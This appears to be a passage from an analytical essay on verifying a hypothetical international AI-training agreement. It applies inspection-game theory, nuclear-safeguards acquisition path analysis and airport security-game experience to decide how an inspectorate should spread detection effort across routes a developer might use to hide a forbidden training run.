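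If the analysts find four of ten staged diversions within the deadline, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection probability runs from 12 to 74 percent, which is too wide to support a conclusion. Finding eight of 20 narrows the interval to between 19 and 64 percent. Because the lower end is then above 17 percent, chip tracking is good enough for the less tempted developer if the estimate for intelligence is right, but the result does not show whether it is good enough for the more tempted one. Even a generous trial program probably overstates detection somewhat, because a team with a fixed budget and a few months will not hide chips as well as a determined government. The inspectorate should also record how long each discovery took because, as Daley says, finding a run after the developer has copied the model provides information but no warning.

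Daley proposes that the parties agree on the threat models beforehand, disclose who funds the tests, have independent groups repeat them, and publish confidence intervals. Where the methods are sensitive, a panel that both sides trust could keep them secret and release only the conclusions and their uncertainty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data center, which would be an obvious place to stage violations on Routes A and B. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing, which would need separate exercises with decoy sites.

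Each exercise should then update the estimates. A simple method treats expert judgment as a small number of earlier trials. Suppose experts estimate that chip tracking has a detection probability of 0.4, and the inspectorate gives their estimate the weight of five trials with two detections. If the next 20 exercises produce only three detections, the new estimate is 5 out of 25, or 0.2. The experts' estimate still affects the result, but its influence shrinks as exercises accumulate.

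Old trial results become less reliable when either side learns. Once a team has used forged disposal certificates to get past the registry, the inspectorate will start checking certificates, and the old failures will understate how well the system now works. Old successes may overstate it, because a new team will look for a different weakness. The inspectorate should therefore give older trials less weight and repeat the exercise after every important change in the hardware or the rules. The Group of Scientific Experts, which tested the methods later used to monitor the nuclear test ban, worked for two decades. Daley argues that AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with national or unofficial exercises before any treaty exists.

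## Finding the route a cheater would choose

The invented regime has eight layers: three on Route A, two on Route B and three on Route C. A government that wanted to sell it to a skeptical parliament might put all eight into the product rule at once. The misses on the three routes would then multiply to

0.14 × 0.30 × 0.336 = 0.014,

and the regime would seem to catch 98.6 percent of violations. That figure would be right for a developer that had to misreport one run, conceal another on declared chips, build a secret data center as well, and get away with all three. But a developer needs only one forbidden model. If it trains the model in a hidden data center, the power sensors and network taps at its declared sites have nothing to detect. It escapes with probability 34 percent, about 24 times what the government told parliament.

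Misses multiply only among layers that watch the same route. Between routes, the inspectorate has to take the lowest figure, because the developer does the choosing:

P = min(0.86, 0.70, 0.66) = 0.66.

If the inspectorate adds a fourth layer to Route A with a detection probability of 0.5, detection on that route rises from 86 to 93 percent, and the false total rises to 99.3 percent. But the developer still builds its hidden data center and escapes detection a third of the time.

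A layer that covers every route does raise the lowest detection probability. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews may do this, since Baker and colleagues expect that either could expose a violation of any of their subgoals. If a whistleblower program had a 30 percent chance of exposing a forbidden run on any route, independently of the other layers, detection would rise to 90 percent on Route A, 79 percent on Route B and 76 percent on Route C, raising the minimum by ten percentage points. But a small, loyal team would defeat the program on all three routes.

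### When a cheater prefers a better-watched route

The minimum is the right measure only if success is worth the same on every route, which will rarely be true. On Routes A and B, the developer already has the chips and could finish the forbidden run in 58 days. On Route C, it must first obtain chips and a building for them. Suppose that takes two years, and by then rivals have better models, so the forbidden model is worth half as much.

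As before, a developer that cheats gets d(1 − P) − bP on average, where d is the gain from success, b the loss from detection and P the combined detection probability. If it can choose among several routes, it prefers to comply only if P is above d/(d + b) on every route. The table shows a developer that would gain 6 from a quick success and 3 from a slow one, and would lose 2 if the inspectorate caught it. All figures are illustrative.

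| Route | Detection probability | Gain from success | Detection needed to deter | Average payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: misreported work | 86% | 6 | 75% | −0.88 |
| **B**: undeclared work on declared chips | 70% | 6 | 75% | +0.40 |
| **C**: hidden data center | 66% | 3 | 60% | −0.32 |

The developer chooses Route B, even though the inspectorate is more likely to detect cheating there than on Route C. An inspectorate that focused only on the route with the lowest detection probability would spend its money on satellites and chip tracking, and it could raise the detection probability on Route C to 95 percent without changing the developer's decision. Adding a third layer to Route B with a detection probability of only 20 percent would raise that route's combined probability to 76 percent, and the developer would no longer expect to gain from cheating on any route.

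Routes may also differ in what they cost and in how severely other states react. If a route costs k whether or not it succeeds, the detection probability needed to deter cheating falls to (d − k)/(d + b). At $30,000 each, the 500 chips for a hidden data center cost $15 million, which might matter to a small company but hardly to a state. The reaction could matter more, because a developer can try to pass off an unreported job on declared chips as a bookkeeping mistake but would have a harder time explaining a secret building. If a developer caught on Route B loses 1 instead of 2, the inspectorate needs a detection probability of 86 percent there instead of 75.

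### Acquisition path analysis

A state that wants material for a nuclear weapon has far more than three routes to choose from, because it can combine declared plants, secret plants and purchases in more ways than anyone could list by hand. The IAEA examines these routes through acquisition path analysis, which covers every plausible sequence of activities that could give a state weapons-usable material. A group centered on the Jülich research center in Germany has turned this analysis into a formal calculation, and *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, gives the formulas.

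The analyst begins by drawing a network in which each point is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or spent fuel, and each arrow is a process that turns one form into another. A state can follow an arrow by diverting material from a declared plant, misusing a declared plant, importing material in secret or processing it in a clandestine plant. If the state has no declared enrichment plant, the analyst deletes the arrows for misusing one. The arrow for clandestine enrichment stays in every state's network because any state could build an undeclared plant. The network ends at weapons-usable material and does not cover building the weapon.

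Experts then grade each arrow for technical difficulty, time and cost, as if there were no inspectors. Each grade runs from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive), and the arrow's score is the average of the three.

Next, software finds every path from the start of the network to weapons-usable material, adds up the scores along each path and ranks the paths by the total. Listner and colleagues set the value of success on a path at

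dᵢ = l₁/lᵢ,

where lᵢ is the total for that path and l₁ is the total for the most attractive one. Success on the most attractive path is therefore worth 1, and success on a path with twice the total is worth 0.5. They keep the unattractive paths in the analysis, since a state might take a difficult path if it has a better chance of escaping detection there.

The last stage is an inspection game in which the state either complies or chooses a path, and the inspectorate chooses a combination of objectives, such as detecting the misuse of an enrichment plant. Each objective has a cost and a miss probability on each arrow. The miss probabilities multiply along a path because the inspectorate can stop the state at any step. Route C works the same way if chip tracking covers the purchase of the chips and satellites cover the construction. A path with many steps is therefore usually less attractive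 and riskier for the state.

The software looks for an equilibrium and converts the inspectorate's payoff into an effectiveness score. The score is 0 percent if the state is certain to violate undetected, and 100 percent if it is almost certain to comply and there are no false alarms. The score is not a detection probability, because if the state violates and the inspectorate always catches it, the score is between 0 and 100 percent, depending on how bad the analyst considers a detected violation. The analyst can repeat the calculation with different budgets to find the cheapest combination of objectives that reaches a given effectiveness.

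Adding up grades gives the same total for one step with a grade of 3 as for three steps with a grade of 1. But a state that lacks the engineers for the hard step cannot take it, while it could work through three easy ones. The formula also gives the same credit for detection at any step. For a forbidden training run, finding the chips on their way to a secret building would be much better than finding the run on its last day, when the response window is about to close.

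### A hypothetical state with 2,060 paths

The Jülich group tried the method on a hypothetical state with a complex civil nuclear industry. Experts supplied the grades, costs and detection probabilities, and the software found 2,060 plausible paths to weapons-usable material. The group selected 21 of them for the game. The table shows four of the 21, each with the lowest detection probability that would deter the state from taking that path.

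| Rank among 2,060 | Path | Total score | Value of success | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Secret import of weapons-usable enriched uranium | 2.33 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 5 | Divert low-enriched uranium, then misuse the declared plant to enrich it further | 3.00 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 14 | Divert material for enrichment, then enrich it in a clandestine plant | 4.33 | 0.54 | 83% |
| 1,509 | Eight steps through declared and clandestine plants | 12.00 | 0.19 | 64% |

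The path at the top has only one step. That step is hard, with an average grade of 2.33 out of 3, but every other path in the selection has at least two steps, and the grades of a path's steps are added together.

The figures in the last column are based on a target rather than evidence of how tempted any state is. The IAEA had considered a 90 percent detection probability sufficient at facilities with a high potential for weapons use, so the group used 90 percent as the threshold for the most attractive path. If the value of success on that path, d, is 1, then the state's loss from detection, b, must be 1/9. The group used this value of b to calculate all the other thresholds with the formula d/(d + b).

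A loss of 1/9 means the state has little to fear from detection, which keeps all the thresholds high. The eight-step path has five times the score of the secret import, but its threshold is still 64 percent. If the state instead lost 2 when detected, as in the two-by-two game, the thresholds would be 33 percent for the import and 9 percent for the eight-step path. The paths would rank the same under both assumptions, but the agency would have to pay for very different amounts of inspection. Bennett's objection therefore applies to the formal method too, since someone still has to judge how much a state minds being found out.

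When Listner and colleagues solved the game, the results depended heavily on the probability of detecting clandestine activity, so they repeated the calculation for several values. They acknowledge that no model exists for estimating this probability. They still want a number, because an agency that can quantify its work only at declared plants will find it hard to justify spending anything on searching for secret ones.

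Listner and colleagues consider several ways to estimate the detection probability for undeclared plants. The simplest is an analogy. Inspectors who use all their measures at declared plants can reach 90 percent, so the analyst assumes 90 percent for undeclared plants if the agency uses all its measures there, and 45 percent if it uses half. Listner and colleagues concede that this is practically impossible to validate, and Iraq's undetected enrichment program is a strong reason to distrust it. The analyst could instead count past detections and misses, but there have been few violations to count. A calculation with Bayes' theorem would need a prior probability of violation for each state, and giving every state the same prior to avoid discrimination would hardly be realistic.

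Their most useful suggestion for Route C is to break intelligence work into planning, collection, processing, analysis and reporting. A secret site goes undetected if any one of these fails, so here the probabilities of *success* multiply. If each part works 90 percent of the time, the whole process works 0.9⁵ = 59 percent of the time. An AI inspectorate that buys more satellite images without hiring anyone to examine them would improve only collection, one of the five parts.

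Other researchers have tried to reduce reliance on expert grades. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) connects an inspection game to a probabilistic simulation of violations at a gas centrifuge enrichment plant. That is practical for a declared plant whose layout the inspectors know. *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge* (Stomps, 2025) examines how to analyze paths when only part of a state's nuclear industry is known, and notes that operational capabilities and detectability are subjective measures that can change over the long term. An analyst would have the same trouble with AI, where chips and training methods change faster than centrifuges do.

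The IAEA now uses software for some of this work. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the agency's evaluation groups use to analyze the paths open to a state and apply the agency's coverage goals in a standard way. The tool sets a performance target for detecting each step and gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspections needed to meet it. Standard procedures help with the political problem of treating states differently, because two states can receive different inspections on account of their industries even though the agency analyzes them in the same way. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) makes the same case for its automatic procedure, which it describes as comprehensive and non-discriminatory.

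*A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016), from the same group, extends the method beyond nuclear material to arms control treaties in general. It allows the path to end in "some other military capability", which could be a forbidden AI model. The subgoals of Baker and colleagues could outline such a network. The developer would start with declared or undeclared chips, obtain computing time that the inspectorate does not know about or misunderstands, and end with a trained model. If experts gave the same grade to the single step on Route B and to each of the two steps on Route C (obtaining the chips and housing them), Route C would have twice the total and half the value of Route B, as in the example of the fast and slow routes.

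### Splitting a violation between routes

In the Jülich model, the state picks one path and takes the whole amount along it. A developer might instead split the forbidden run between Routes B and C, with 250 chips on each.

If the developer splits the run, both halves must escape detection. If each half were as visible as a whole run, the chance of both escaping on Routes B and C would be 0.30 × 0.336, or about 0.10, and the inspectorate would catch the developer 90 percent of the time. Splitting therefore helps the developer only if the halves are much harder to detect than a whole run. If both are equally visible, each half's detection probability must be below about 42 percent for the split to beat a hidden data center alone, because 0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.336, the hidden data center's chance of escaping.

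Whether it falls that far depends on how the layers work. When an inspectorate samples chips at random, each misused chip adds a small chance of detection, so halving the number of misused chips changes the miss probability to its square root. If all the layers worked this way, the split run would escape with probability √0.30 × √0.336 = 0.32. That is between the probabilities for the two routes alone (0.30 and 0.336), so the developer would have a slightly better chance of escaping detection by putting the whole run in the hidden data center.

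By contrast, layers with fixed thresholds can miss a split run entirely. Suppose the inspectorate investigates a power reading only if it suggests at least 500 misused chips, and looks into missing chips only if at least 500 have disappeared from the registry. Each half of the run then falls below the threshold, so these two layers will never detect it. The framework of Baker and colleagues covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a developer that could split a large run into small enough parts might take some of them outside the scope of verification.

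Their remedy, a threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit, is enough if the cheater splits the violation between two routes. If the cheater uses three, the inspectorate needs a threshold of one third on each route, because three parts that are each below a third cannot add up to the whole. For sampling at the illustrative data center, the goal would fall from 500 misused chips to about 167, and the sample would have to grow from 46 chips to 137. A larger number of honest developers would also have to explain themselves, since a job a third the size of a forbidden one could now attract attention.

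The inspectorate can avoid some of this by adding up the discrepancies it finds before comparing them with a threshold. If power readings suggest that 250 declared chips are doing unreported work, and another 250 registered chips are missing, the total is 500, even though neither discrepancy would justify an inspection alone. But the people who read the power meters and the people who keep the registry must then share their figures, including the small discrepancies that each would normally ignore. The method also fails for chips that were never registered.

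### Moving to another route

A developer may respond to better inspections by changing its route. Suppose it had built its hidden data center before the agreement took effect, so Route C is as fast as the others and success there is also worth 6. Its average payoff from cheating is now +0.69 on Route C, +0.40 on Route B and −0.88 on Route A, so it chooses Route C.

The inspectorate responds by raising detection on Route C from 66 to 90 percent. The developer leaves its secret building empty and runs the job on Route B, where it still expects to gain 0.40. Only the first four percentage points of the improvement reduced the developer's expected gain. Once Route C reached 70 percent, it was no better for the developer than Route B, so the other 20 points had no further effect. To deter this developer, the inspectorate has to raise detection on both routes above 75 percent, which depends on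 how it divides its effort.

Strengthening one route can deter cheating altogether instead of displacing it to another route. For a developer that gains 4 on every route, cheating is slightly profitable on Route C (+0.02) but unprofitable on Route B (−0.20). If the inspectorate closes Route C, this developer has no profitable route left. The benefit of strengthening a route therefore depends on the cheater's next-best route, which is a good reason to keep long lists of paths like the Jülich group's 2,060.

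States that sought nuclear weapons have sometimes switched routes when new opportunities appeared, so an inspectorate should expect its ranking of routes to go out of date even if the inspectorate does nothing. Switching also takes time. A developer that moves from declared chips to a hidden data center may need years to build the site, which gives the inspectorate time to look for the purchases and the construction. An inspectorate that can't close every route may still benefit from pushing the developer toward the slowest one.

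### Cheaters who do not know the odds

The model assumes that the cheater can rank the routes, but one could object that nobody knows enough to do so. The inspectorate itself would have trouble saying whether chip tracking works 10 or 60 percent of the time, and a developer planning a secret run presumably knows even less.

A poorly informed cheater is no harder to detect than a well-informed one. A developer that picked one of the three routes at random would face an average detection probability of 74 percent, compared with the minimum of 66 percent if it chose the best route for evading detection. Avenhaus and Krieger likewise require the designer of an inspection scheme to assume that the violator acts strategically, which is sensible for planning even if many real violators do not.

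Deterrence, however, depends on what the developer believes. Listner and colleagues say that their equilibrium requires only that both sides care about the risks and benefits they face. But a developer can care about its risks and still misjudge them, and with several routes, its errors are more likely to lead it to cheat. Suppose the true detection probability is 70 percent on all three routes, and a developer that gains 3 if it cheats undetected and loses 2 if caught would comply at anything above 60 percent. It estimates each route independently, and each estimate is equally likely to be 20 percentage points too high or too low. With a single route, it would wrongly decide to cheat half the time. With three, it would do so 7/8 of the time, because only one route has to look like 50 percent.

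The developer's estimates are right on average, but it acts on the most encouraging one. It will probably regret this, since the inspectorate still catches it 70 percent of the time, but it will already have broken the agreement. The inspectorate would need a true detection probability above 80 percent on every route to deter the developer regardless of its errors. The figure of 7/8 is somewhat pessimistic, because a developer that misjudges one route will often misjudge the others in the same direction, and a cautious government might refuse to act on a guess.

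The inspectorate may also be wrong about which route looks attractive, as outside experts probably would have been about Iraq's enrichment program. It could check its ranking in blind trials by giving each team a fixed budget and deadline and letting the team choose its own route. If the calculation ranks hidden data centers as the most attractive route but most teams choose to misuse declared chips, the inspectorate should review the experts' scores for difficulty, time and cost.

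## Dividing limited inspections among routes and sites

The inspectorate needs detection above 75 percent on all three routes to deter the developer that gains 6 on any route and loses 2 if caught. Detection is already 86 percent on Route A, but it is 70 percent on Route B and 66 percent on Route C, and the inspectorate has a limited budget for improving those two.

The best way to spend the budget depends on how the detection probability changes with effort. A convenient assumption is that x units of effort on a route multiply its miss probability by e^(−x), where e is about 2.718. Each unit then cuts the miss probability to 37 percent of its previous value, as adding an independent layer with a detection probability of 0.63 would. Random sampling fits this assumption almost exactly. At the data center with 500 misused chips among 10,000, one unit corresponds to sampling 20 more chips. The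 regime and all its figures remain illustrative.

### Starting with the most attractive route

Suppose the inspectorate has one unit of inspection effort to divide, and success is worth the same to the developer on every route. The inspectorate should first put effort into the route the developer likes best, until that route is no better for the developer than the next one. It should then divide effort between those two, keeping them equally attractive to the developer, until they are no better than the third.

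Route C comes first, with a miss probability of 0.336 against 0.30 on Route B. The effort needed to bring them level is

ln(0.336/0.30) = 0.11.

Routes B and C each get half of the remaining 0.89, because they now have the same miss probability and the same effort reduces it equally on both. This brings Route C's total to 0.56 and Route B's to 0.44. Both end with a miss probability of 0.19, or 81 percent detection. Route A still has a higher detection probability than either, so it gets nothing.

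| Use of one unit | Route A | Route B | Route C | Weakest route | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not spent | 86% | 70% | 66% | 66% | just under 4 |
| All on C | 86% | 70% | 88% | 70% | 4.7 |
| One third each | 90% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 6.3 |
| 0.44 on B, 0.56 on C | 86% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 8.4 |

No other division of the unit does as well. Any effort moved to Route A would have to come from Route B or Route C, and the developer would then use whichever route had lost effort. The detection probabilities on Routes B and C reach Route A's only once the inspectorate has allocated 1.64 units, and it divides any further effort among all three.

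An equal split wastes a third of the effort on a route that the developer did not intend to use, though it looks fair and is easy to defend. It would still deter the developer that gains 6, but only just. The plan that deters that developer with the least effort puts 0.18 units on Route B and 0.30 on Route C, which brings each to 75 percent, plus a small margin.

The rule gives a route more effort when effort works less well there. Hidden data centers are hard to find, so suppose a unit of effort on Route C has only half the effect of a unit on Route B. The inspectorate should then give Route C 0.74 units instead of 0.56 to keep the chance of detection equal on the two routes. The chance of detection on the weakest route is then 77 percent. An inspectorate that measured success by violations found per dollar would tend to favor Route B and leave Route C open to violators.

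### When success is worth more on some routes

A developer that cheats gets (d + b)β − b on average, where d is its gain from success, b its loss from detection and β the miss probability. If d and b are the same on every route, the routes are equally attractive when their miss probabilities are equal. If d or b varies between routes, the inspectorate has to equalize the developer's expected gain instead, which leaves some routes with a lower miss probability than others.

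In this example, a developer still has to build its hidden data center and would lose two years doing so. It gains 10 from a quick success on Route A or B and 5 from a slow one on Route C, and it loses 2 if caught. The table gives the detection probability and the developer's average payoff on each route.

| Route | No extra effort | One unit, equal detection on B and C | One unit, equal expected gain on B and C |
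|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 86%, −0.32 | 86%, −0.32 | 86%, −0.32 |
| **B** | 70%, +1.60 | 81%, +0.31 | 85%, −0.24 |
| **C** | 66%, +0.35 | 81%, −0.65 | 75%, −0.24 |

If detection is equally likely on both routes, the developer still gains by cheating on Route B, and the inspectorate puts more effort into Route C than it needs to. With the same total effort, giving Route B 0.71 units and Route C 0.29 deters cheating on both routes by removing the gain.

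Someone has to estimate the gains. In *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities*, Canty and Avenhaus (1996) derive optimal inspection probabilities for locations within a state when inspectors may also look for undeclared activities. The probabilities depend on a subjective assessment of how important each location is. If that assessment is wrong, the plan may not deter a violation. For example, the plan with 75 percent detection on Route C would fail against a developer that gained 8 on every route, perhaps because it had already secretly finished its building, while the equal-detection plan would barely deter it. An inspectorate that isn't sure Route C is slow should therefore be reluctant to treat it as less important.

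### Inspections that come in whole units

So far we have assumed that the inspectorate can divide its effort as finely as it likes. It can do that with sensor budgets and chip sample sizes, but a team of inspectors can be in only one place at a time. Suppose the unit of effort is a single team, which spends each 60-day period either checking declared data centers (Route B) or following up leads on hidden ones (Route C).

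If the team always works on Route C, the developer uses Route B and faces a 70 percent chance of detection. If the team alternates between the routes, the developer can fit the forbidden run, which takes 58 days, inside one period. It waits until the team is busy at the declared sites, then trains its model in the hidden data center. Its chance of detection is then 66 percent, the same as if the team did not exist.

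The team is useful only if the developer cannot tell where it will go. If the inspectorate draws lots and sends the team to Route C with probability 0.56, the average detection probability is 78 percent on both routes. The exact odds matter much less than the unpredictability, since a coin toss would still give 77 percent on the weaker route. But the draw has to be truly random. If a planner avoids sending the team to the same route twice in a row because that doesn't look random, the team will rotate between the two routes and the developer can predict its next visit.

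The lottery does slightly worse than the 81 percent from divided effort, because the first half unit on a route reduces the chance of a miss more than the second does. *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) gives a general rule for an inspectorate that watches two parties and sometimes misses violations. The inspectorate should spread its effort in fixed shares if each extra unit adds less detection than the one before, and concentrate it all on one party chosen at random if each extra unit adds more.

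The second case arises when a small team is nearly useless. Suppose four inspectors can search a data center properly and have an 80 percent chance of finding a violation, while two inspectors see only what the host shows them and have a 20 percent chance. Sending two to each of two sites gives a 20 percent chance of detection at both. Sending all four to a site chosen by coin toss gives a 40 percent chance at either site. If two inspectors had a 60 percent chance, the inspectorate should split the team. The choice depends on how well half a team performs, which the inspectorate could measure in the same exercises as its other detection probabilities.

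With several teams and sites of unequal importance, the inspectorate needs a draw that gives each site its own probability of inspection. Suppose it has two teams for five declared data centers and wants to inspect them with probabilities 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to two. It can give each site a segment as long as its probability, lay the segments end to end along a line two units long, and draw a random point in the first unit. The teams then inspect the site at that point and the site one unit further on. If the draw is 0.3, they go to the first and third sites. Each site gets its intended probability, and both teams are always used. The teams should arrive at their sites at the same time, because a visit to the fifth site always comes with a visit to the second. If one team reached the fifth site early, a developer that saw it arrive could safely cheat at any of the other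 three.

### Limits on what one site will bear

Agreements often limit how much inspection any one place has to accept, and the inspectorate has an overall budget as well. Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, solve a game with both kinds of limit. One violator faces one inspector at several sites, and its probabilities of violating at the different sites add up to at most one. If it violates at site i, where the inspector has spent xᵢ, its payoff is

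aᵢ − bᵢxᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the temptation at site i without inspection, and bᵢ is how much each unit of inspection reduces it. The inspector chooses how much to inspect each site, subject to a ceiling for each site and a total for all of them.

Their first example has seven sites, with temptations of 30, 25, 20, 18, 12, 10 and 7. Each unit of inspection at a site lowers the violator's payoff there by 1, and the ceilings are high enough not to matter. The table shows the violator's highest possible payoff when the inspector divides its budget optimally.

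| Total budget | Sites that receive inspection | Violator's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 30 |
| 5 | Site 1 | 25 |
| 15 | Sites 1 and 2 | 20 |
| 21 | Sites 1 to 3 | 18 |
| 45 | Sites 1 to 4 | 12 |
| 55 | Sites 1 to 5 | 10 |
| 73 | Sites 1 to 6 | 7 |
| 122 | All seven | 0 |

This is the same rule as in the three-route regime, but with a linear relationship instead of a curved one. Each additional unit of inspection lowers the violator's payoff by less because inspectors must keep that payoff equal across more sites. The first five units lower it by 5, but the last 49 lower it only from 7 to zero. If the inspector has a budget of 100 units, the violator can still expect a payoff of about 3, so a regime may look generously funded and still fail to deter violations.

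In the second example, Deutsch and colleagues lower the inspection limits at two sites. The temptation at site 4 is 18, and the inspector can now allocate at most 8 there, so the violator can always get 10. The inspector needs a total of 55 to reduce the violator's payoff at the more tempting sites to 10, and allocating more has no effect on the violator.

An AI agreement could easily contain such a ceiling. A state might let inspectors into a military data center only once a year, or the inspectorate might have too few analysts who can recognize a disguised building. If the inspectorate can put at most 0.2 units of effort into Route C, the chance of detection there cannot exceed 72 percent. The developer that gains 6 then cheats, however much effort the inspectorate puts into other routes. Avenhaus and Kilgour find that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can make inspection considerably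 less efficient. Before negotiators give up access at a site, they should check whether that site sets the limit for the whole regime.

Deutsch and colleagues also report that a larger budget can lower the inspector's payoff. With a budget just under 5, the violator always cheats at site 1, where the inspector spends the whole budget. Just above 5, sites 1 and 2 are equally attractive to the violator, and in equilibrium it moves a third of its violations to site 2, which is still barely inspected. The inspector's payoff drops from 50 to 33 and recovers only when the budget reaches 7.5. They compare this with Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow everyone's journey.

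The result is weaker than it sounds because the plotted payoff leaves out the basic harm that a violation causes at each site. That harm doesn't change the equilibrium, but it does change the inspector's payoff. If a violation at site 1 is worse than one at site 2 by more than 50 on the model's scale, the move to site 2 leaves the inspector better off. The violator's payoff also never rises as the budget grows, so in this model a larger budget may fail to improve deterrence but doesn't weaken it.

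### Buying monitoring equipment or sending inspectors

A regulator that spends money on monitoring equipment has less left for site visits. Deutsch, Goldberg and Perlman (2019), in *Incorporating monitoring technology and on-site inspections into an n-person inspection game*, model this tradeoff for an environmental regulator overseeing several factories, each of which has an incentive to pollute. The regulator first decides whether to invest in monitoring technology, then chooses its inspections while the factories choose whether to pollute. The technology can make inspections more efficient and better at deterring pollution, but in one of their examples more factories pollute with it than without it.

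A similar problem can arise in the three-route regime, even with technology that is good value. Suppose a package of sensors for declared data centers costs as much as 0.6 units of inspection and has the effect of 0.9 units, but only on Route B. If the inspectorate buys it and spends the remaining 0.4 units on Route C, detection rises to 88 percent on Route B but reaches only 77 percent on Route C. Inspections alone would have achieved 81 percent on both, so buying the sensors makes the regime worse even though they have 50 percent more effect than inspections of the same cost.

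If the same package required half as many units, it would leave 0.7 units for Route C, and the weakest route would reach 83 percent. The equipment's value depends on whether it frees effort for the routes it doesn't monitor. AI verification risks investing in equipment that doesn't, because engineers can design instruments for declared chips much more easily than for buildings that nobody has found. A program that funds whatever is ready to build will tend to put its money into Routes A and B.

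### Many plans can deter

The equalizing rule gives one plan, but an inspectorate with enough resources usually has many that deter. For the developer that gains 6 on every route, any division of the unit deters if it gives Route B more than 0.18 and Route C more than 0.30. The inspectorate can divide the other 0.52 among the routes however it likes. On a graph of effort on Route B against effort on Route C, the plans that deter form a triangle. The triangle shrinks as the developer's gain rises, and at a gain of 8.4 only the equalizing plan is left.

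Marc Kilgour named such a set of plans the *cone of deterrence* in 1992. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate the cone for inspection dates instead of sites. In their example, an inspectorate can make one surprise visit on one of three possible dates before a final inspection that always reveals a diversion. The operator gains d for each period before detection and then loses b. If b is twice d, a lottery that gives the three dates equal probability leaves the operator no gain from cheating, and so do many other lotteries. If b is 11/6 times d, the only lottery that deters gives the first, second and third dates probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If b is any lower, no lottery deters.

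Those last odds do not depend on b or d, so an inspectorate can use them without knowing how tempted the operator is. If any lottery can deter the operator, one with these odds does. Avenhaus and Krieger think this matters in practice because one can often estimate the payoffs only roughly. The division of 0.44 and 0.56 has the same advantage as long as the routes are equally valuable to the developer. If they are not, the best division depends on their relative values, which the inspectorate has to judge.

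However, the equalizing plan may work badly when the inspectorate is unsure of something other than the payoffs. If satellites cannot recognize a half-megawatt site, detection on Route C starts at 52 percent instead of 66, and the plan's 0.56 units raise it only to 72 percent. The developer that gains 6 would then cheat. A plan that puts 0.20 units into Route B and 0.80 into Route C is also inside the triangle, and it deters this developer whether or not satellites can recognize the site. Detection is then at least 75 percent on Route B and 78 percent on Route C. A sensible inspectorate would use its spare effort to guard against an error in its least certain estimate.

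The inspectorate could also use the spare effort for diplomacy, for instance by visiting every party's sites equally often. Equal treatment requires more total effort when the parties differ. A developer uses one route at a time, so effort on the routes it ignores is wasted. But several states can cheat at once, so the inspectorate needs the sum of the effort required to deter each one. Suppose one state gains 6 from a violation and another gains 4, and both otherwise resemble the invented regime. Deterring the first takes 0.48 units and deterring the second takes 0.01. With 0.6 units in all, the inspectorate can deter both, but if it has to treat them equally, each gets 0.3 and the first state cheats.

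In *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources*, Avenhaus and Canty (2011) look for a rational way to distribute inspections among states. They use a formal, quantified approach because the Non-Proliferation Treaty originally stressed objectivity. *An inspection game with multiple inspectees* (2007) gives a method for assigning staff to facilities in several countries when each country decides according to its national interest. Bennett's objection applies to both approaches.

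### Evidence from airports, ports and trains

Security agencies have used this kind of calculation for almost two decades. In a *Stackelberg security game*, a defender with limited resources commits to a randomized plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker observes the plan before choosing where to strike. The solution closely follows the equalizing rule: the defender gives more protection to more valuable targets and chooses the actual patrols at random.

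ARMOR, which began planning patrols at Los Angeles International Airport in 2007, appears to have been the first such system in use, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). The police could not watch every terminal at once. They placed checkpoints on the approach roads and sent bomb-sniffing dogs to the terminals, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), and ARMOR drew a random combination of these placements from the solution of the game. A similar program, IRIS, has scheduled US air marshals since 2009, and another, PROTECT, plans Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. For the Coast Guard patrols, analysts grouped nearby targets into areas, according to *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018). Other applications include screening more than 800 million US air passengers a year and patrolling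 over 2,500 square kilometers of conservation land, according to *GUARD* (2025).

This record shows that large organizations will follow a randomized plan, even though officials often dislike leaving decisions to chance. There is much less evidence that the plans deter anyone. Seizures of firearms and drugs increased significantly after the Los Angeles police adopted ARMOR. That suggests better detection, but the increase could also have come from other changes at the airport, such as extra officers or more smuggling. The designers built ARMOR to counter terrorists rather than smugglers, and attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one would be likely under any schedule.

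*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) acknowledges this problem. It considers only one of the systems, TRUSTS, to have had a true field evaluation, because nobody can run controlled experiments against real terrorists. TRUSTS schedules fare checks on trains and in stations. Fare dodgers are common and not very dangerous, so the researchers could run what was until then the largest field test of a security game, measured by its length and the number of officers. The paper also reports experiments in which people played the attacker. Defenders did better when their model allowed for attackers who do not always choose the best target, with both novices and security experts.

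An AI inspectorate would resemble the train inspectors in some ways, but it would monitor a handful of states instead of thousands of passengers. A transit agency can change its inspection schedule and count the fare dodgers a month later, but an AI agreement might go ten years without a confirmed violation, and its inspectors would not know whether their plan had deterred all violations or failed to detect them. An attack that airport security fails to stop is also obvious, while a training run that inspectors miss may leave no trace that outsiders can recognize.

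The airport police also know where all eight terminals are and need no one's permission to enter them. Treaty inspectors can choose randomly among declared data centers, so the airport experience probably carries over fairly well to Route B. On Route C, they have no list of sites to choose from. They can still randomize which regions to photograph or which chip purchases to trace, but a patrol at the right terminal is far more likely to find something than an analyst who has the right region.

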